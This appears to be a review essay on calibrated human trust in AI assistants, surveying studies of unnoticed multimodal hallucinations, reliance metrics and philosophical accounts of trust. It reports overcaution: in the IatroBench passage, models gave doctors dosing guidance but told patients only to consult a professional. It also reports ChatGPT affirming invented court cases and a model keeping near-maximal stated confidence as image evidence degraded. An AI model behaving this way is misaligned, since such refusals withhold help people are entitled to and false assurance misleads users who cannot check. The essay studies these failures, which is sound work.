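*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured which errors people notice. A hallucination here is a statement that contradicts the picture. To produce many of them, the researchers told a model to describe pictures exhaustively, speculate boldly and never answer "unclear" or "unknown". They turned its output into short descriptions, some entirely correct and others with exactly one wrong word. Forty volunteers saw these descriptions alongside the pictures and had 15 seconds for each pair to find the wrong word or decide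 that there was none. Five people judged each pair.

The researchers classed an error as obvious if at least four of the five people found it. They classed it as elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took over 12 seconds. They counted 351 obvious errors and 219 elusive ones. The obvious errors were mostly invented objects or clear mismatches with the scene, while the elusive ones concerned materials, small details and positions. In one picture of a boat, everyone noticed that "cloudless" was wrong, but only 20 percent noticed the error in a claim that the boat was wooden. The median response to that claim took 2.3 seconds, so many people had evidently accepted it almost at once.

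These numbers don't show how common elusive errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers set out to provoke errors. Unlike most users, the volunteers also knew they were looking for mistakes, although a worried user might spend more than 15 seconds looking. Looking harder helps with only some errors. The woman can see if the assistant gets the colour of her mole wrong, but if it describes an uneven border correctly and misjudges what the border means, she can't tell from the picture.

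Pang and colleagues then tried to suppress the two kinds of error separately. They recorded a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing an input, for descriptions with elusive errors and for correct ones. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction in which the two differ. They could then remove some of the activity in that direction:

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}} x$$

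Here $x$ is the model's activity, $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. Obvious errors gave a different direction, and each direction worked best on its own kind of error. In one small model, removing the direction for obvious errors cut the error rate by 32 percent on obvious errors and 25 percent on elusive ones. In the test, the model judged whether a description matched a picture, so the result does not directly show what would happen when a model writes its own descriptions. But it suggests that developers who work mainly from the errors users report may make less progress on errors that users don't notice.

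### When the user cannot see the picture

Blind people, and many people with low vision, cannot compare an answer with the picture. They use multimodal assistants to read labels, choose clothes and learn what social media photos show. An assistant might mistake a cleaning product for shampoo or misread the dose on a medicine bottle, and its description would sound the same as a correct one.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes how blind and low-vision users already check what an assistant tells them. They retake the photograph from another angle, try a second app, use their other senses or ask a sighted person. Sometimes they can spot a mistake because the description is implausible, as when it places an accordion in a kitchen. But these checks take time, and a sighted person is not always available.

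Chen and colleagues built a tool that makes it easier to compare several models. It prompts three models for three descriptions each. Another model splits the nine descriptions into small factual claims and groups claims about the same thing. The user then hears one combined description that includes the alternatives, for example that a table top is marble, glass or wood, and how many descriptions support each. A summary lists where the models agree, where they disagree and what only one mentions.

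Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the tool in an experiment with nine pictures. For three of the pictures they got a single description, for three a list of all nine descriptions, and for three the tool's combined version and summary. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims they considered unreliable. They flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the tool. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7 with a single description, 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the tool.

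Flagging more claims helps only if the flags are correct, so the researchers checked each flagged claim against its picture. With single descriptions, participants correctly flagged 18 claims that were false or went beyond what the picture showed, and wrongly flagged 5. With the tool, they correctly flagged 91 and wrongly flagged 13, so correct flags increased much more than wrong ones. But nine descriptions are likely to contain more mistakes than one, and these counts do not show what share of the mistakes participants caught. The researchers had also picked difficult pictures, for which lower trust made sense. With an easy picture, the same loss of trust could lead someone to reject a good description.

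The participants' reasons for flagging also changed when they saw several descriptions instead of one. With a single description, 13 of their 24 flags were for lack of detail, much as the readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues gave more credit to longer explanations. With several descriptions, well over 90 percent of the flags were for inconsistency. Inconsistency is a better sign of error, since two conflicting descriptions can't both be right, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that all three models make.

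### Citing a video

Some assistants now search videos for evidence and cite them in their answers. A reader can search a cited web page for a key word in a few seconds, but she may have to watch a cited video for half an hour to find one sentence. Many videos have a transcript, which shortens the search for anyone who knows where to find it, but a transcript leaves out whatever appears only on the screen and may contain mistakes.

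In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) investigated how often the videos an AI assistant cites support its claims. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2,100 questions on medicine, economics and general knowledge and asked for claims backed by YouTube videos. After removing very short claims and those that cited more than one video, they had 11,943 claim-video pairs. Three other models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, judged whether each video's transcript, title, description and upload date supported the claim.

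The two more lenient judges rejected between 3.7 and 6.5 percent of the claims, depending on the subject. GPT-5.2 rejected between 12.2 and 18.7 percent, because it was much stricter about exaggeration. To check the judges, two people labelled about 200 claims between them, and the models' verdicts matched these labels in 80 to 95 percent of cases.

Few of the rejected claims directly contradicted the video. The lenient judges mostly objected to precise details, such as a date or a name, that were not in the material they had. Such a detail may be true, since the assistant could have learned it elsewhere, but the video provides no evidence for it. The detail also makes the claim sound better researched, so a user is unlikely to realize it needs checking.

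The judges had only text, so they could wrongly reject a claim that rested on a chart or a demonstration. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello tested this by giving one judge the videos for a sample of about 1,000 pairs, half of which it had previously rejected. The judge then changed its verdict on about 125 claims from unsupported to supported, roughly a quarter of those it had rejected. The main figures therefore probably overstate the problem, although most of the rejected claims stayed rejected.

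Videos do not appear to be worse sources than web pages. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello mention a 2023 audit of text-based search in which citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of statements, though the systems and standards differ too much for a fair comparison. They argue that even a modest error rate does more harm with videos, because users have almost no realistic chance of catching the errors. This is plausible, but they did not study users, so they have not shown how much less often people check videos than web pages.

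### Showing the verdicts separately

If merging inputs hides what each one contributed, one remedy is to show people a separate verdict for each. Mishra and colleagues tested this with advice about used cars. Their 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had bought or assessed used cars, but were not professionals. Each participant saw 16 listings from a German sales site, with photographs, specifications such as mileage and year of registration, and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

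The advice came from GPT-5.1. For each listing, the researchers asked it for one verdict based on the photographs and price, another based on the specifications and price, and an overall verdict based on everything. All participants saw the overall verdict, which was right for 12 of their 16 listings. Half of them also saw the two separate verdicts. Within each half, 60 participants got short written explanations and 60 did not.

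| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The separate verdicts made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8 to 74.7 percent, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. Because the advice was right three times out of four, correct decisions rose by 2.2 percentage points, but this gain was not statistically significant. Explanations raised correct decisions by about 3 points, which was significant under the test planned in advance, but they did not make people measurably better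 at telling right advice from wrong.

None of the four groups was as accurate as the advice. A participant who accepted every overall verdict would have been right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in about 21 percent of all decisions and wrong advice in about 10 percent, so overriding the advice made them less accurate overall.

Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. Seeing the agreement evidently reassured them, raising acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and cutting rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications conflicted, people rejected between 46 and 47 percent of wrong advice whether or not they could see the conflict, so they evidently did not treat it as a warning.

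The researchers had deliberately made agreement uninformative. They put together a pool of 64 listings in which the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they conflicted. The verdicts agreed for 24 of the 48 listings with right advice and for 8 of the 16 with wrong advice. Applying the kind of ratio that Goldman used for agreement among experts gives

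$$\frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{24/48}{8/16} = 1$$

so agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. If it had been, participants who followed it might simply have been using good evidence, and the researchers could not have isolated the persuasive effect of agreement.

This design also limits how far the results apply to ordinary use. In real systems, conflict between a photograph and a list of specifications may well predict mistakes, and people might learn to use it if they later found out which advice had been wrong. The participants got no such feedback, so they could not learn that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment. The results for wrong advice also come from only 16 listings, eight with agreement and eight without.

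The remedy is also limited because the separate verdicts came from separate requests to the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. They also did not show how much the photographs had contributed to the overall verdict. A buyer could learn that the model approved of the price based on the photographs alone and still not know whether the photographs had affected the advice she received.

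### Reasons, tone and stated confidence

An assistant can also explain step by step how its conclusion is supposed to follow from the picture. This gives the user more to check, but she may not check it carefully. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants in the United States a picture and a short account of an everyday situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the dataset's majority opinion, which they used in place of a correct answer.

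When the verdict matched the majority opinion, 31 percent of participants noticed a missing step, 55 percent a contradiction and 51 percent an invented detail. When it went against the majority, the figures rose to 48, 82 and 78 percent. People who agreed with a verdict also tended to say they trusted the system. Park and colleagues infer that people examine reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion.

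The figures for intact reasoning suggest another explanation. When the verdict matched the majority, 4 percent of participants reported an error in it, but 27 percent did when the verdict went against the majority. Subtracting these false alarms from the detection rates leaves fairly similar results: 27, 51 and 47 percentage points for verdicts that matched the majority, and 21, 55 and 51 for those that did not. People may have been more willing to call the reasoning faulty when they disliked the verdict, but no better at finding its faults. The calculation is rough, and some of the false alarms may have been justified, because reasoning that leads to an unpopular verdict may have a real weakness.

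Confident wording made people less critical. Park and colleagues added words such as "definitely" and "obvious" to the reasoning without changing its content. The share of participants who reported an error fell from 38 to 31 percent for verdicts that matched the majority and from 62 to 52 percent for verdicts that did not, while trust barely changed. Hedges such as "perhaps" made little difference. The experiment varied written tone, so it does not show whether a confident or humanlike voice would have a similar effect. Spoken answers are also harder to check, because a listener cannot glance back at an earlier sentence.

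Assistants may also put a number on their confidence. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that a statement such as "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, and that researchers make a category mistake when they assess it as if it were a measurement. According to the paper, such a statement about a picture resembles an eyewitness report. People expect a witness to be right about as often as she claims, but they also expect her to become less certain if she learns that the light was poor. Her reasons should support the degree of confidence she expresses, and her account should fit what was there to see.

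Average calibration can miss failures of this kind. Suppose an assistant claims 95 percent confidence about every photograph and receives equal numbers of sharp and blurred ones. If it is right about 99 percent of the sharp ones and 91 percent of the blurred ones, its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, but it does not warn the owner of a blurred photograph that its answer is less reliable. Researchers could find the problem by measuring calibration separately for sharp and blurred photographs, but they still would not know whether the reasons the assistant gave supported its confidence, and this is the stronger part of the argument for treating its statements as testimony.

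The paper includes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The test added noise to the images, covered parts of them, or challenged the model's answers in words, sometimes without a reason. The model cited specific visual details to support its answers, but when an image got slightly worse, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even though the evidence it cited had become weaker. A test of one model on 30 items is enough to illustrate the argument, but not to show how common the failure is.

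## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

An assistant's stated confidence can be right on average and still mislead a user whose photograph is blurred. Trust can fail in the same way, because a user may know roughly how often an assistant is right overall but be unable to tell whether it is right this time. Much of the work on defining and measuring calibrated trust deals with this problem.

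### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's capabilities. Lee and See added two properties, resolution and specificity, to describe how fine the match must be.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a dermatologist tries five AI assistants that correctly classify 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of skin marks, and rates her trust in them at 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 out of 100. Her average rating equals their average accuracy, but her resolution is poor because her trust rises only slightly with large increases in capability.

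Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part or aspect of a system. Someone with high functional specificity trusts some of a system's functions and modes more than others. For example, the woman with the mark on her forearm might trust her assistant to name a houseplant but not to judge a mole. Lee and See also list temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. A user who still judges an assistant by last year's version has low temporal specificity.

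It is hard for users to develop functional specificity in their trust of a general-purpose assistant, because it comes with no list of functions that they could learn one by one.

### Trust for the right reason

Trust can also match a system's capability by accident. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines warranted trust by its cause. In the paper's terms, a contract is something the user trusts the system to do, such as classifying skin marks correctly or treating people of different races equally. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The user's trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

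Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a well-designed interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so a user who trusts a system for its looks will often be trusting a good one. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model behind the interface got worse. Researchers can test for this by measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted.

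The experiment can show that capability affects trust, but not that trust is at the right level. If a model's accuracy fell from 90 to 50 percent and people's trust fell from 90 to 85 out of 100, some of their trust would be warranted, but they would still trust the model far too much. Someone who trusts the model because she admires its interface might happen to trust it exactly as much as she should. Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust can have either property without the other.

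Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. In the first case, a user understands how the system reached its answer and recognises the method as sound. Jacovi and colleagues point out that laypeople facing a task for experts don't know what good reasoning would be, so they cannot gain this kind of trust however simple the system is. The woman is in this position, so she has to rely on how the system has behaved in tests.

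They also argue that trusting a model to be correct is different from believing that it is accurate overall. For example, two models might each answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. One guesses at random, while the other is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about everyone else. A user who learns this from an explanation of the second model's behaviour can sensibly trust its answers about that group, even though its overall accuracy is no better. To do so, she needs to know what separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

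### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose a user knows that an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and she accepts 80 percent of its answers. Because she cannot tell which ones are wrong, she chooses at random. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as good decisions, she makes 68 good decisions. If she had accepted every answer, she would have made 80.

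More generally, if a share $q$ of the answers are right and she accepts a share $a$ of them at random, her share of good decisions is

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

With $q = 0.8$ this comes to $0.2 + 0.6a$, which is highest when she accepts everything. She was right about the assistant but mistakenly used her belief as a quota for how often to accept its advice. Participants in the used-car experiment also lost accuracy by overriding advice that was usually right.

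She could do much better or worse at the same acceptance rate, depending on her discrimination. She would have made 100 good decisions if the 20 answers she rejected had been the 20 wrong ones, but only 60 if all 20 had been right.

### What people do when they disagree with the advice

The two rates introduced at the start, for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, do reflect discrimination. But they have a weakness, which Schemmer and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If a person had already reached the same answer as the system, she counts as having accepted its advice even though it changed nothing. They therefore record what people decide before they see the advice, and look only at cases in which either the person or the system was right and the other was wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance,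 describe the two resulting measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first decisions corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first decisions followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first decisions kept after wrong advice}}{\text{right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a trainee doctor sorts 100 photographs of skin marks into harmless and suspicious, sees an assistant's advice on each, and makes a final decision. On her own she is right about 60, and the assistant is right about 80. Both are right about 50 and both are wrong about 10, and she keeps her decision whenever they agree. They disagree about the other 40 photographs, with these results:

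| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Photographs | Older term | Schemmer and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

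Her RAIR is 16 out of 30, or 53 percent, and her RSR is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. By the older rates, she accepted 66 of the 80 right answers (83 percent) and rejected 6 of the 20 wrong ones (30 percent). Her rate for right advice is higher than her RAIR because it includes the 50 photographs on which she needed no help. Her rate for wrong advice is lower than her RSR because it includes the 10 on which she and the assistant made the same mistake, so nothing prompted her to think again. Those 10 mistakes still matter to the patients, which is a reason to report the older rates as well.

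RAIR and RSR suit people who could attempt the task alone. The woman with the mark has no diagnosis of her own to start from, so neither measure can be calculated for her. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the advice, which limits what the research shows about people like her.

### Relying too little, or on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. But when researchers sort the mistakes by type, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

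The trainee's results are puzzling in the same way. Her final decisions were right for 72 photographs, fewer than the assistant's 80. But she seems to rely on it too much, because she accepted 70 percent of its wrong answers and rejected only about 18 percent of its right ones.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by measuring reliance only where the person and the system disagree. The reliance level is the probability that the final decision $a$ follows the system's recommendation $y^{AI}$ when it differs from the person's own, $y^{H}$:

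$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

The trainee followed the assistant in 20 of 40 disagreements, so her reliance level is 50 percent. Guo and colleagues compare this level with that of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose 30 of the 40 photographs are sharp and the assistant is right about 27 of them, while 10 are blurred and the trainee is right about 7 of those. A rational decision-maker who knew this would follow the assistant on sharp photographs and the trainee on blurred ones. She would be right about 34 of the 40, which would bring her total to 84 of the full 100. Her reliance level would be 75 percent, so by this standard the trainee relies on the assistant too little.

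The next step is to divide her lost performance between two causes. Let $R$ be the rational decision-maker's score, 84, and $B$ the trainee's, 72. Between them lies $R^m$, the best possible score for someone who follows the assistant in exactly half of the disagreements. She would follow it on 20 sharp photographs and get 18 right, then follow the trainee on the other 10 sharp ones and the 10 blurred ones and get 8 right. With the 50 on which both were right, that makes 76. Finally, $\Delta$ is the most that good judgement could add to the better of the two working alone, here $84 - 80 = 4$. The two losses are

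$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} = \frac{84-76}{4} = 2$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta} = \frac{76-72}{4} = 1$$

The trainee lost eight photographs by following the assistant too rarely and four by following it on the wrong ones. These causes call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with mistaken beliefs about a system's accuracy may just need to see its test results, while people who can't tell good advice from bad may need better explanations or a stronger reason to think about each case. They applied the framework to three well-known experiments and report finding sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had left out.

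The value of $\Delta$ also shows that even perfect judgement would have gained only four photographs over accepting all of the assistant's advice. A researcher who saw the trainee do worse than the assistant might try to improve the trainee's judgement, even though it could add little to the assistant's advice.

All of these scores can be calculated only after the decision, once the right answers are known. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes this point about measures of whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Someone who had the right answers at the time of the decision would not need the advice. Ferrario and colleagues add that such measures ignore the time and effort the improvement takes.

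### When an answer is worth checking

A user who has to decide now can still reason about probabilities and costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of a check that always settles the matter. If she acts without checking, her expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If she checks, she pays $c$ whatever the result. Acting unchecked is better only if

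$$(1-p)L < c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a mistake would cost 1,000 and a check costs 20, an answer is worth using unchecked only if it is more than 98 percent likely to be right. If a mistake would cost only 100, that threshold falls to 80 percent. A cheaper check raises the threshold. If a check costs 1 and a mistake would cost 1,000, the threshold is 99.9 percent.

Sometimes no check is possible. If acting on a right answer gains $B$, and doing nothing neither gains nor loses anything, the user should act only if

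$$pB > (1-p)L$$

Suppose a hungry walker has no phone signal, and an assistant that runs on her phone identifies a mushroom as edible. If she values a safe meal at 10 and being poisoned at −100,000, she should eat the mushroom only if the answer is more than 99.99 percent likely to be right.

In both rules $p$ is the chance that this particular answer is right, which can differ a lot from the system's overall accuracy. The assistant from the discussion of Goldman calls 90 percent of harmless marks harmless, but also 30 percent of dangerous ones. If 1 in 100 of the marks that people photograph is dangerous, its reply "harmless" is right 99.7 percent of the time. But the woman's mark has grown and her father had melanoma. If 1 in 10 marks with that history is dangerous, "harmless" is right only 96.4 percent of the time for people like her, although the assistant's overall accuracy barely changes,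 from 90 to 88 percent. With a loss of 1,000 and a check costing 20, most people could act on the reply, but she should see a dermatologist. The figures are invented, but they show that whether to act on an answer can depend on facts that she knows and the assistant does not.

How much someone should rely on an answer depends on its accuracy, the stakes, and how hard the answer is to check. People seem to make some allowance for this. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people were less likely to overrely on a system when a right answer was worth much more to them, for example when it would save them from sending an unprofessional email to a boss rather than help them judge the sentiment of a tweet.

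Most real checks catch only a share $d$ of wrong answers, and such a check is worth making only if $d(1-p)L$ exceeds $c$. A check that catches half of them and costs 20 is not worth making once the answer is 96 percent likely to be right. A greater difficulty is that users have to estimate $p$, and most have little to base an estimate on.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

The assistant could supply the estimate by stating its confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that even a well-calibrated figure does not always give a rational user everything she needs, because she has to combine it with her own opinion.

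Suppose a reader must decide whether each of 200 online remarks is sarcastic. A model gives each remark either a 60 or an 80 percent chance of being sarcastic, and the reader has her own impression of each. The table shows how many turn out to be sarcastic.

| Reader's impression | Model gives 60% | Model gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 30 of 50 (60%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Sincere | 30 of 50 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
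| All remarks | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The bottom row shows that the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. But among remarks that seem sincere to the reader, those the model rates 80 percent likely to be sarcastic are sarcastic less often than those it rates 60 percent likely. This could happen if the model's higher rating comes from exclamation marks, and a reader who finds a remark sincere despite them has usually noticed something the model did not detect.

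When a remark seems sincere to the reader, her best policy is to answer "sarcastic" if the model gives a 60 percent chance of sarcasm and "sincere" if it gives 80 percent. Almost nobody would do this, because a sensible person treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to believe something. If 60 percent is enough to change her mind, 80 percent will be too. She would then judge 38 of these 70 remarks correctly, while the best policy would get 42 right.

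Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a policy monotone if higher confidence never makes the person less inclined to give the positive answer. They prove that where reversals like the one in the table occur, every monotone policy performs worse than the best possible policy. Where the model's confidence is aligned with the person's, so that no such reversals occur, some monotone policy comes close to the best. Their data from experiments with people fit this account. The higher the model's confidence, the more people raised their own, whatever they had thought beforehand. Reversals also appeared in three of the tasks (Art, Sarcasm and Census).

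A developer can find this problem only by asking users for their own opinions and checking the model's calibration separately for those who lean each way. Checking calibration across all users at once will not reveal it.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Raees and Papangelis argue that the answers do not show whether people rely on the system appropriately. For example, someone may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with her. A higher score is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before, so confusion arises when researchers treat any increase as progress.

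Behavioural measures can also be uninformative. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies from 729 search results, each of which used at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI system, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures alone shows whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Thirteen studies measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance.

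Researchers also use different terms for the same behaviour. When a person starts out wrong and then accepts correct advice, most researchers call this appropriate reliance or correct AI reliance, but Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing rates of overreliance across studies therefore have to check that the rates describe the same behaviour.

The review covers only studies with suitable measures, so it does not show how often other researchers confuse trust with reliance. Its 22 studies also have little in common with everyday use. Twenty recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment does not measure trust if participants risk nothing by following the advice, because trust involves accepting that one may come to harm.

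Nearly all the measures also assume that advice is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject it. An assistant's reply about a mole might describe the colour correctly, misjudge the border and recommend a sensible next step. Raees and Papangelis found very little work on how to measure reliance on partly correct answers like this.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI systems. Following Annette Baier, they hold that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance, such as relying on a shelf to stay up, can only be disappointed. On this view, we can properly trust only those who can take responsibility for their actions.

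Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains why the distinction matters for research. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and they trust them to have followed accepted procedures and reported honestly. They also depend on instruments they don't understand, and trust the people who designed them, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. But the computations of many AI systems are so fast and complex that no human could grasp every relevant step. Nobody can therefore take full and informed responsibility for the results, and Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on these systems "blind".

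The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has proposed a less demanding idea of trust, as an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts a rope in this sense if she has stopped asking herself whether it will hold. Koskinen accepts that people may feel this way about objects, but treats whether they are justified as a separate question. A responsible scientist should not adopt an unquestioning attitude towards an instrument without good reason to think it reliable.

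*Caveat Usor*, a short defence of Nguyen's idea, largely concedes this point. It treats trust as a cluster of related attitudes, only some of which require the trusted party to be a person. People can therefore trust an AI system in the sense of not questioning what it tells them about a subject, but they should never do so blindly. They need to be vigilant, meaning ready to start questioning the system when signs of unreliability appear, like a driver who isn't listening for engine trouble but would notice a strange noise. Vigilance protects people only against errors with noticeable signs, which a fluent but mistaken answer about a mole may lack.

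Another reply, from Durán and Formanek, is that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if it consistently produces reliable results and they have tested it thoroughly by methods that are not themselves opaque. Koskinen agrees that this describes what many scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

This dispute leaves the substance of calibrated trust intact, because its measures cover people's willingness to depend on a system and their actual dependence on it, and a critic could call both reliance. Koskinen's argument matters more for what happens after a mistake. A patient whose doctor misjudges a mole can ask the doctor to account for the decision. When an AI assistant wrongly calls a mole harmless, the company can answer for how it tested and advertised the assistant, but if Koskinen is right, nobody can fully account for why the assistant made that judgment.

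### Right answers accepted for bad reasons

If two lawyers accept the same correct summary of a court case, one after reading the judgment and the other because the summary looked professional, every behavioural measure described so far scores them the same. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that this misses what matters, and that evaluators should ask whether reliance is warranted. By this they mean that a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on, checking, disputing or ignoring a particular output.

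They require a system to meet three conditions, one of which is epistemic humility. This means that the system communicates the limits of its competence in a way users can act on, and keeps doing so when they question it further. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were, a failure that a warning in its first answer would not have prevented.

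Epistemic access means that users can in practice inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study in which three legal research tools made fabricated or unsupported claims in their answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that did not support the claim, and a lawyer can discover this only by reading the case and working out what the court decided.

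A system resists epistemic injustice when it does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In the IatroBench benchmark, models gave more complete guidance when a question seemed to come from a doctor than when it seemed to come from a patient, although the clinical facts were the same. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose of medication, while a patient with the same problem was told only to consult a professional. Measures of reliance also miss this kind of case, because a patient who receives a refusal has no advice to accept or reject.

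Karnatak and colleagues hold that a system must meet all three conditions, and that doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. They are especially concerned about "misinformed deference", in which people pay careful attention to misleading signs of reliability. The readers who gave more credit to longer explanations may be an example.

Accepting a right answer for a bad reason may do no damage in that case, but a lawyer who judges summaries by their appearance will also accept the next professional-looking one, which may be wrong. Over many cases, his low rate of rejecting wrong advice would reveal the problem. If the tool rarely makes serious mistakes, however, that could take years, and until then only examining his reasons would show the danger.

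The requirement of access is harder to defend in full. Hardwig's patient cannot inspect or contest the basis of a diagnosis, but he may still be reasonable to accept it. Ferrario and colleagues similarly argue that a patient can be justified in accepting what a doctor and an AI system conclude together, given a good record on the task and other evidence that the process is reliable. If they are right, published test results on photographs like hers could give the woman adequate grounds for accepting the assistant's answer, even if she has no insight into how it reached that answer.

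It is also doubtful that warrant always requires resistance to injustice. The psychiatrist in the example may have excellent grounds for relying on the instructions, even though the same model fails patients. That failure is a serious fault, but it does not obviously weaken those grounds. Karnatak and colleagues describe their framework as normative and do not say how much humility or access is enough, so evaluators would have to decide that for each use.

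### Decisions with no known right answer

The measures and the checking rule all assume that an answer is right or wrong and that someone can eventually find out which. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many decisions don't fit this assumption. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, but there are no trees to shelter under, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool was right about the distance, so her trust in it was well placed, but we can conclude almost nothing from this about whether she made a good decision. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

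Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker knows the options and what could happen, and knows the probabilities or could in principle find them out. In a large world, she cannot list everything that might happen and may not be sure what she wants. Leonard Savage, who developed much of the standard theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory to large worlds. Benk and Sokol think researchers have made a similar mistake with calibrated trust, by taking an idea from the supervision of industrial machines and applying it to medical, legal and personal decisions without asking whether it fits. In their view, experiments hide the problem by turning open-ended decisions into artificial ones with a fixed set of answers.

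They direct the same criticism at Guo and colleagues, whose rational decision-maker needs a known payoff for every outcome and a known probability for every case. A defender of the decision-theoretic approach could reply that without this benchmark, researchers cannot call a person's reliance excessive. Hullman and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the framework, found that experiments on AI advice often fail to specify the decision that participants face. They conclude that such studies can describe what people do but cannot show that they did it badly. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well the person framed it and chose how to make it, but they admit that this is difficult and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

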